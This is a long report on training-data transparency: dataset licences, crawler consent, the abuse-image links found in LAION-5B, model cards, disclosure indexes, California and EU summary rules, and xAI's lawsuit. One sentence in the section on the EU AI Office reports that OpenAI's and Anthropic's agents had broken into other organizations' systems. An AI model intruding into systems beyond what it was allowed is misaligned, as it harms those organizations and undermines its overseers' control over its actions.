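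In their 2021 datasheet for BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent had to write "unknown" for when the creators collected the books and whether they had kept the raw files. They also couldn't be sure that Google had used this version for BERT. Developers had already trained more than 30 language models on BookCorpus, so the datasheet came too late for those, but it gave later users good reason to remove duplicates and check copyright notices. The unofficial replacement, BookCorpusOpen, takes free books from the same site, so it has the same problem with consent.

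### Missing and mistaken licences

A dataset's licence sets out what other people may do with it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, checked how well popular websites record these licences (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The group searched papers, code repositories and web pages for the creators' own licences for 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. It then compared those licences with the labels on three sites, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets.

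| Label on Hugging Face | Datasets | Creator allowed commercial use | Creator limited use to non-commercial or academic purposes | No licence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 462 | 176 | 122 | 164 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 107 | 3 | 93 | 11 |
| None | 1,289 | 677 | 217 | 395 |

Only 176 of the 462 datasets labelled for commercial use had their creator's permission for it. A company that avoided every unlabelled dataset would have missed 677 that it was free to use. Many of the errors seem to have come from people mistaking the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

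Careful tracing reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from about 70% to 31%. But Mahari and colleagues recorded the licences that creators had declared, and many creators had copied text from the web that they may have had no right to license. They also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its outputs to build competing models, as a ban on commercial use. It is disputed whether those terms bind people who didn't generate the outputs themselves.

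The team put its results into a free search tool, the Data Provenance Explorer. According to the MIT News article *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, the tool also produces a short summary of each dataset's creators, sources and licences. The team's work repaired the records of the audited datasets, but a newer audit suggests that ordinary record-keeping is still poor.

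*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traces datasets into models and models into applications. It focuses on permissive licences, which let people reuse a work if they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets and 4.2% of the models labelled with a permissive licence included its full text. Among models trained on datasets that had both the text and a notice, 28% kept the notice. Applications kept a model's notice in only 6% of cases.

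Someone who labels a dataset as free to use presumably wants people to use it, so the missing text doesn't mean that creators object. It becomes a problem when a developer later has to prove that it had permission.

### Consent that changes after collection

Permission is harder to establish for web pages, because owners can change their minds. They use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and set further conditions in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), another study from the Data Provenance Initiative, examined about 14,000 websites that supplied three large text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived copies of the sites from January 2016 to April 2024.

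In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the AI-developer and web-archive crawlers in the study. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year, and news sites accounted for much of the change. Restrictions in terms of service were broader, covering 45% of C4.

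The two signals often contradicted each other. Site owners also blocked some companies' crawlers far more than others. Sites that held 26% of the text from C4's largest sources blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites that held only 4% blocked Meta's. Many owners probably blocked the crawlers they had heard of.

C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a site that refused crawlers in 2024 did so five years after its pages were collected. To show whether the developer had permission, a record needs the page's address, the date of collection and the terms that applied that day. Even with such a record, a site without a robots.txt file in 2019 hadn't necessarily agreed to anything, and Longpre and colleagues don't claim it had. They measured what site owners asked for and didn't test whether crawlers obeyed.

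"Consent in Crisis" forecast that website owners would fully block another 2% to 4% of the text in the datasets it audited by April 2025. Some developers have responded to such restrictions. For example, the Swiss public institutions behind Apertus, an open language model released in 2025, left pages from earlier crawls out of training if the websites' owners had later refused crawling.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

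*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports finding links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images with their captions. The non-profit LAION compiled the list from the public web, and Stability AI trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

Thiel relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a tool that computes an image's fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA fingerprints still match after small changes to an image, unlike the fingerprints a developer would use to commit to a dataset. Thiel also used exact fingerprints, looked for images that resembled the matches, and ran image classifiers. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the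 abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. The search found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images.

LAION had filtered the data for such material before release, and its leaders had discussed the risk in public chats, as 404 Media reported. A datasheet could therefore have described the filtering accurately and still left readers falsely reassured. Finding out that the filter had missed some images required testing the data itself.

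LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the report, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It had earlier computed exact fingerprints of the original images to stop anyone from swapping them for false ones (LAION, 2024). It could therefore compare these fingerprints with about 16 million from child-protection groups in Britain and Canada without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008.

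LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, but that figure covers only images that those groups or Thiel had already identified. The groups' lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the removed links came from Thiel's list alone. Exact matching against official lists would have missed nearly half of the 2,236 removed links.

Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete whatever is missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. LAION could find the illegal links, and other people could remove them too, because the provenance records included an address for every entry and a fingerprint for many.

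Cleaning the dataset didn't change models already trained on the images. Thiel asked for "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images to be withdrawn. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION's announcement, when the company Runway removed it and described this as a planned retirement of old code. The removal didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

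### How complete ordinary records are

Auditors spend months on datasets they choose for their importance, but most users have only the developer's documentation. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111, or 43% (the paper gives 44.2%). Popular models were more likely to have a card, so models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

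Keyword searches found a section on training in 74% of the cards, but a section on limitations in only 17% and one on evaluation in 15%. About a third of the training sections described the training data, which is roughly a quarter of the cards, or one in ten of all the models. Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and software had apparently filled it in for 542 of them.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately relative to those of similar models. A developer who knows the model could presumably write a card even faster, so lack of time is a weak reason for not writing one.

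*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card in January 2026, though the cards' quality was very uneven. Information about training data is much rarer. In work cited by *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Pepe and colleagues found that 14% of 159,000 models disclosed their training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues started with about 152,000 models that users had liked or that were ancestors of those models, and could link 26% to a named dataset, even when they counted datasets listed only for an ancestor.

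By one measure, disclosure is getting worse. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators checked 2,875 of the most-downloaded models. Up to 2022, 79% of downloads went to models whose training data were disclosed and available, compared with about 40% in 2025. Some of the decline may reflect a shift towards newer kinds of model, such as large text generators, whose developers were never as open.

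### What the standards capture

A standard format lets software search and combine records that people would otherwise have to read one by one. Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, has spread quickly. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that over 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires it for dataset submissions.

Most of these records come from software on the hosting site, which inspects the files and lists their structure. It can detect a column called "income", but not who collected the figures, whether the people described consented, or what biases the collectors noticed. An extension to Croissant has 20 fields for this information, but it usually exists only in the paper that introduced the dataset, if anywhere. Developers fill in the corresponding sections of dataset cards on Hugging Face less than 2% of the time.

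Creating a Croissant record also usually starts with uploading the data to a public site, which a hospital or a credit vendor can't do with confidential files. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that creates the record on the data owner's computer. In tests, the tool's output agreed with reference descriptions 97% to 100% of the time. The vendor in the loan example could use it to create a record without uploading the loan files, but its staff would still have to write down how they obtained them.

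Other standards come from software, where companies list a program's components and their licences in formats called SPDX and CycloneDX. Both formats have extensions for AI models and datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes lists of this kind that software generated for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. They scored 54 out of 100 on average for completeness, and the scores correlated strongly (0.89) with how much the developer had written in the model card. A score like this counts a filled-in field even if the entry is false, and the licence audit found that many of the labels on Hugging Face were wrong.

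### What the records leave out

Even with better compliance with these standards, records might still omit the reasons behind a dataset. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions and afterwards document them as "a clean, linear narrative". Readers learn what the dataset contains but not why, and they can't see that its makers could have decided differently.

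BookCorpus's creators wrote that they left out books under 20,000 words because shorter stories might be noisier. Bandy and Vincent point out that the website Smashwords had a filter for books over 20,000 words, which probably explains the exact number. The published reason may be sincere, but it makes a convenient website setting look like a research decision.

The same thing could happen with the £40 phone bill that took as many points off an applicant's score as a missed mortgage payment. Perhaps one credit bureau didn't supply the size of each default, and the vendor's staff gave all defaults the same label to meet a deadline. A datasheet might state only that they labelled each loan "repaid" or "defaulted". The applicant would have a much stronger complaint if she knew that they had considered using the amounts and decided against it.

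Fully open projects answer part of this criticism. Ai2 has published OLMo's training data, the software that filtered it, and experiments in which it trained small models on differently filtered data. The Apertus team has also released its data-preparation scripts. Outsiders can read the rule that excluded a page, change it, and see what the dataset would have contained. They can challenge a decision even if nobody wrote down the reason for it.

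Code and experiments don't show which options the team never tried, or which it rejected because of cost or a deadline. Orr is right that this information matters, but some of it would be easy to keep. A vendor could maintain a dated list of major decisions about its data, with the alternatives its staff considered and the name of the person who decided. If staff write each entry when the decision is made, they can't easily change the account later to make it look better.

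### Open datasets and closed models

These audits all covered public datasets, while most commercial models train on data that outsiders can't see, so the results can't be used to estimate how many licences are missing from a private collection or how many illegal images it contains. Private datasets might have better records, since a company that buys archives from publishers presumably keeps the contracts. They might also be worse, because no outsider will find the mistakes.

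Outsiders then have to take the company's word even for basic facts, such as which datasets it used. After the LAION report, OpenAI said it didn't use the dataset, according to Fortune (2023). Google had built its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset, and decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Outsiders could have repeated Google's audit because the dataset was open, but they had no similar way to check OpenAI's statement.

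Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse images give a rare view of closed training data. In 2025 the company scanned data from the public web before training and sent more than a million reports to the US clearinghouse for such material. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a clearinghouse official told Bloomberg that the reports contained almost nothing about where the images came from, so nobody could act on them. LAION's list, despite its faults, had a web address for every image, but Amazon replied that it didn't have such details because of how it sourced the data.

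In a letter to a US senator that April, Amazon (2026) reported that its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 items and confirmed 4,376 as abuse images. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew those reports. It also gave the clearinghouse web addresses for the confirmed images "where available", but didn't state in the letter how many had one.

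## Surveys of what AI companies disclose about their data

Amazon gave those figures to a senator, but most public facts about closed training data come from model documentation, company websites and official forms. Several research groups survey these documents and score how much companies disclose about data that outsiders can't inspect.

### One hundred questions

The best-known survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023. It covers foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers write 100 questions, called indicators, and define an adequate answer to each. They then collect what each company has disclosed about its flagship model and award a point for every adequate answer.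 They also discuss the answers with the companies, some of which publish more as a result.

Twenty of the questions are about training data:

- Twelve cover where the data came from. A company has to name its five largest sources of licensed data, for example, and disclose how it paid for them and how it treats the people who write or label new data.
- Three cover what the company did to the data, why, and by what technique.
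- Five cover the finished dataset, including its size, its languages, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it.

The other 80 questions cover topics from water use to whistleblower protection. Each question is worth one point, so a company could disclose nothing about its data and still score 80.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | Where the answers came from |
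|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the team collected |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, and documents that the team collected on the other six |

The average score fell sharply in the most recent edition, from December 2025, partly because the test had become harder and the mix of companies had changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter, so that an answer had to be useful to count. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each, which lowered the average.

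The survey's method also contributed a lot to the rise in 2024. Companies could disclose new information in the reports they submitted, and they did so for an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. This was a real gain in openness, but the companies disclosed the information because they were asked for it.

Comparisons that are more reliable than the averages show that some companies clearly became less open, even if the 17-point fall overstates the change for the industry. In 2025, 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. Within each edition, all six faced the same questions, so harder questions alone can't easily explain this reversal. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used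 for training in 2024, but stopped doing so in 2025.

Scores differ more between companies than from year to year. IBM scored 95 in 2025, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78. Seven companies in the middle, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 36. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. On questions about data, computing power and other inputs, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest. This may be because corporate customers ask about data before they sign a contract, which users of a free chatbot can't do.

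A company can let anyone download a model's weights without making the model's data public. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, and they scored 32 and 26.

### California's twelve topics

A voluntary survey depends on companies being willing to answer. California's AB 2013, the law whose requirement shrank from "a description" to "a high-level summary", has made some answers compulsory since 1 January 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the twelve topics that a developer of generative AI must cover on its website:

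1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. What the data do for the system
3. The number of data points, for which a range will do
4. The kinds of data points
5. Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data, or all are in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate information about consumers
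9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
10. When the developer collected them, and whether it still does
11. When it first used them
12. Whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and applies to companies of any size. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to the public may therefore have to publish a summary too.

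Several of these topics require only a yes or no, and the answers are easy to guess for a big chatbot, because a company that has collected a large part of the web will have copyrighted text and personal information in its data. The first topic could be the most informative, but its wording allows very broad answers. OpenAI's California statement, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's statement also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Grok would learn almost nothing from comparing the two statements.

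### The European form

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. They must use a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". One purpose of the template, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, is to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

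The form is six pages long. It starts with the model's name and the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video. The longest part covers sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The last part covers opt-outs by rights holders and the removal of illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that companies can disclose less about licensed data. Companies must publish the form on their own website and wherever they publicly distribute the model, by the time the model launches in the EU.

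California and the EU emphasize different facts. Companies fill in the European form for a particular model, and it has boxes for the names of datasets, crawlers and websites. But it has no box for whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, which California requires companies to disclose. Neither law helps the refused loan applicant much, because a credit model that only produces scores is neither generative nor general-purpose.

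### How OpenAI filled it in

In September, for example, OpenAI published a completed form for its flagship model. The answers below come from that document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Item | OpenAI's answer | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top band on the form | Whether it was 11 trillion or 100 trillion |
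| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | Which of its many releases |
| Licences from rights holders | Neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", with a note about "broad partnerships" | Who the partners are and what they supplied |
| Private datasets from other suppliers | Yes, covering many subjects | Who supplied them |
| Most relevant websites crawled | Types of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services | The name of a single site |
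| User data | OpenAI "may use" conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | How much it did use |
| Synthetic data | Made with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and some unnamed models | Which outside companies' models |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and matching files against known material | Which of these OpenAI applied |

A few of the answers are useful. The novelist learns that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, so she can opt her website out of future crawling. A ChatGPT user learns that conversations may be used for training and where to switch that off. The row about synthetic data is more specific than anything in the California statement.

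The box about websites matters most to people whose work is online, and it is where OpenAI's summary falls furthest short. The template calls for a list of the top 10% of sites. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that the scope of this rule was unclear to companies from the start. OpenAI listed no sites, so a forum owner who reads "community and general-interest sites" can't tell whether that includes her forum.

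The dates are also puzzling. OpenAI dates the crawling from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company didn't exist until 2015. The early date may refer to pages somebody else had collected, but the summary doesn't explain it. It also doesn't obviously fit with the 2018 date in the California statement, though both could be right under different definitions of collecting. A lawyer who wanted to know whether OpenAI collected a client's page before or after the client changed its terms of use would have to ask the company.

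The summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI could presumably train a later version on newer data without a new form, provided it considers that version part of the same lifecycle.

### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the European form into a marking scheme with 242 checks. These include 84 on the document as a whole and its general information, 46 on crawled data, 27 on private datasets and 14 on user data. The checks feed into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it).

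A search in January 2026 found five summaries of training data. By then, many major developers had released new models without publishing one. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* shows that OpenAI and Google had briefly described their data in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and that Mistral had done much the same in its technical documentation. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summary in March. The duty to publish one already applied to new models, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

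Publication picked up as the deadline came closer. Before the deadline, the blogger Kieran Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, now including OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Five days after enforcement started, the research group that Blankvoort and Pandit belong to had found 39 summaries, as it reported in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December it had found 80, including some from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Its running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has grades for 64 of them.

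| Model | Company | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries got a B or better for usefulness, and none of those came from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. All eight graded summaries from Anthropic and all six from OpenAI got a D+. A nearly complete form can still be hard to act on. For example, the German company Aleph Alpha got an A+ for transparency but a C+ for usefulness.

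The disclosures of the three best-known developers have somewhat different weaknesses. Google uses one document for a whole family of models, even where the models differ a good deal, which makes it hard to tell what data went into any one of them. Anthropic publishes a separate summary for each model, and these show real differences within a family. But it tends to write that "some data" dates from before a certain day, which doesn't show when it collected the rest. OpenAI also uses this wording, and it had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

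AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5's summary 85 out of 100 for the transparency of the document as a whole and 71 for its general information. The overall grade was only a C, so the sections on data sources presumably scored lower.

Providers across the industry left out other information in August. None named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but didn't say which release they used, although each release is a snapshot from a particular time and anyone can look up its contents. Mistral didn't name its crawler, so site owners wouldn't know what to block. xAI's section on illegal content didn't mention child sexual abuse images, even though researchers had found such images in the LAION-5B dataset.

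These grades reflect one group's judgement of what the law requires, and the group campaigns for fuller disclosure. The AI Office might accept less. Still, anyone can see which boxes were left blank or answered evasively, and OpenAI's list of site types is hard to read as a list of sites.

### What enforcement has changed

Enforcement has led companies to publish more summaries, but the share of models covered has not risen. In August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models needed one, which is 66% coverage. By December, it had found 80 and considered 46 missing, or 63%. In between, companies had released new models, and the Lab had become stricter about which ones count as separate. Fourteen of the 46 missing summaries were for Google models. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the Lab couldn't find one for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra.

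Four of the missing summaries were for IBM's Granite models and two for Writer's Palmyra models. The list has no summaries from either company, though both are among the three most open companies in the Transparency Index. IBM may well have published most of the same facts elsewhere, and the group warns that summaries are hard to find and that its list is preliminary. Still, a score of 95 on a voluntary survey doesn't predict whether a company has published the summaries that the law requires.

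Chinese developers changed more visibly. In August the group knew of one Chinese company, MiniMax, that had published a summary, and by December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had also done so. The summaries were mostly poor, though no worse than those of several American companies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have prepared already. According to Mätzler, they should have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing a systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply with its contents. Companies with systemic-risk models got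 extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers areas such as safety testing, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

Training data therefore seems to be only part of what the Office wants to know about. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, says that the Office sent requests to both companies after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, and the Office sent them because the documents that the companies had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient. Readers who find a public summary insufficient can't send such requests, although the Office has opened a complaint tool. The Office is also looking into the public summaries and could fine companies whose summaries don't comply.

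### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI sued California in December 2025 to stop AB 2013. Datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", it argued, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its view, even a partial account of its sources could show competitors which data to collect, and forcing it to give that away would amount to taking its property.

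This argument has some merit. If a company found that transcripts of chess lessons made its model better at planning, a rival would want to know. The argument is much weaker for most of the twelve topics, because no competitor gains from learning that a dataset contains copyrighted text. California replied that xAI hadn't identified any secret it would have to publish. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the trial judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues and complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

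xAI has since published a European summary for Grok 4.5 that got a better grade for usefulness than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. That makes it harder to believe that any high-level summary would ruin the company. It could answer that the summary does no damage because it is so vague, and that California might one day insist on more.

The other main argument concerns free speech. The First Amendment to the US constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and courts apply it more strictly to some kinds of speech than to others. xAI wants the strictest test, under which California would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is tightly fitted to that reason. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", which would bring a milder test (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate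 court*, 2026). Bernal thought the state was probably right about that.

California must still justify AB 2013, and it argues that the information helps consumers. Jacqui Irwin, the legislator behind the law, wrote that consumers could use it to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI responds that the state has shown only "consumer curiosity", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

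California's lawyers stress how general the summaries can be to show that the law is a light burden. But more general summaries are less useful for comparing products, which is what the law is supposed to help people do. A law that required companies to name the main datasets would be a greater burden but much easier to justify.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues.

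Nine days before the hearing, the same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court found it probably unconstitutional to require reports on the risks that climate change poses to a business or on "Scope 3" emissions, which come from suppliers and customers. It let the state keep requiring companies to report their direct emissions. A summary of training data looks more like a report of direct emissions, since it states facts about what the company itself did. But the judges may disagree, and the loose wording of AB 2013's topics weakens that comparison.

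Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for xAI might undo other AI transparency laws, including future ones and those that cover more than data. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, has filed a brief in favour of transparency. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that laws like this one can break that control.

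### Vagueness as legal caution

A company may also keep its answers vague because precise ones could cost it money in court, a perverse incentive that Shen and colleagues describe. The summaries fit that explanation, since the AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of them mentioned any data source at issue in lawsuits over AI training. For example, Reddit is suing Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries don't name the sites it crawled.

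The best grades are further evidence that legal caution limits disclosure. The companies that got a B or better for usefulness include Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which build on openly available data, and Adobe and Bria, which advertise that they train on licensed images. Precise answers carry little legal risk for them. But their datasets are also smaller or tidier, which makes them easier to describe, so legal caution can't be the only explanation.

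Companies could instead give the details to a regulator in confidence. The AI Office could then check whether they had respected opt-outs, without the companies having to give evidence to people who might sue them. This would not help the novelist, who needs the evidence herself. If her claim is good, the risk the company wants to avoid is simply having to pay her.

### Does anyone have to list every work?

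Another California bill, AB 412, was meant to provide the information the novelist needs. As introduced in 2025, it would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and to answer copyright owners who asked about their own works.

Neither AB 2013 nor the European form requires developers to list every copyrighted work in their training data. The AI Act states that the summary should be comprehensive in scope and not technically detailed. Opponents object that nobody can list every copyrighted work in trillions of words of text, and they are right. Copyright arises as soon as someone writes something down, without registration, so it covers almost every blog post, forum comment and product review. Often nobody knows who wrote them, and no register exists against which a developer could check them all.

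Checking whether the training data contains one particular work is much easier. The owner supplies the text, and the developer searches for it. Ai2's tool already does this within seconds, and a company that can afford to train on trillions of tokens can presumably afford an index. Such a search would give authors the membership access that Shen and colleagues think they need.

The rule would still need careful drafting, but the difficulties don't make the task impossible. It would need a standard for how close a match must be and a fixed period for which the developer must keep the data, or at least the index, to answer requests. A small firm that fine-tuned another company's model can't search data it never had, so the duty would have to fall on whoever did the original training.

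### What a count can't check

The Transparency Index and the European grades measure what companies publish about their data, not the data itself. They show fairly reliably which companies name their datasets, and a reader can check most of the scores by opening the same documents. Microsoft's F for its Phi-4 summary and IBM's 95 are therefore not evidence of whether either company's training data is good or lawfully obtained.

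The grades also can't show whether a full answer is true. Blankvoort and colleagues grade "correctness", but someone who has only the summary can at most check it for contradictions and against other published facts. If OpenAI had ticked the wrong band for the amount of text, or left out a dataset, the grade would probably be the same. A false but specific answer could even score higher than a truthful answer of "other".

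In a California copyright case, Meta had to identify the magazines it had used to train its AI. It named nine issues from a 17-year period. The plaintiffs pointed out how few these were, and the judge told Meta's lawyer that the number "seems rather fanciful to me", as Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports. A survey that counts named sources would have given Meta credit for those nine issues.

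## Vendor claims and withheld facts tested by regulators, courts and outside evaluators

Meta had to defend its list of nine magazine issues because the plaintiffs could demand an answer and a judge could disbelieve it. No one with that kind of power examines most vendor claims about AI. But in a few cases, a regulator, a court or an independent researcher has compared what a company told its customers with what it had done.

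### Five claims and what would verify them

Vendors usually make some combination of five claims in their sales material for AI products. Each claim has a weak meaning that is easy to satisfy, but buyers often have a stronger one in mind.

| Claim | Weak reading | What would verify the stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | The product prints reasons next to each score | Rerunning real decisions with the stated reason changed, through the deployer's whole system |
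| Traceable | The vendor keeps logs, or has written a datasheet | Choosing past decisions and training files at random and having the vendor follow each one back to its source |
| Responsibly sourced | The vendor has a contract with whoever supplied the data | The licences, the suppliers' own sources, and a search of the files for material that slipped through |
| Open | Anyone can download the model | Data, code and a licence complete enough for a stranger to repeat the training |
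| Independently validated | Somebody outside the company ran a test | A published test of the same version, on cases like the buyer's, by people the vendor didn't choose |

A buyer can check some vendor claims by using the product. Researchers disproved the promise of hallucination-free legal citations by asking the tools legal questions. But no amount of testing a credit model would show a lender whether the vendor had permission to use the old loan files. To find that out, the lender needs records or someone who can demand them.

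### A hundred thousand faces

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software that other firms built into home security systems and smart-home panels. Its website promised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against the company in December 2024. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

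Developers routinely make variants of a picture by cropping, flipping or darkening it, so that the model learns to handle bad photographs. This also inflates the image count, since ten versions of each face turn 100,000 people into a million images. The website also claimed training on "millions of images", which might have been true if the variants counted, but the FTC's charge was about "millions of faces". A credit vendor could similarly describe 200,000 borrowers as two million loan records, so it makes sense to ask how many different people the data cover.

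IntelliVision had also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. It had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which tests face recognition software and publishes the results. The algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of December 2023, the algorithms weren't among the best 100 on one basic measure, how often the software fails to recognise that two photos show the same person. Any customer could have looked this up. But nobody outside the company could have counted the faces, so that figure presumably came from the company itself.

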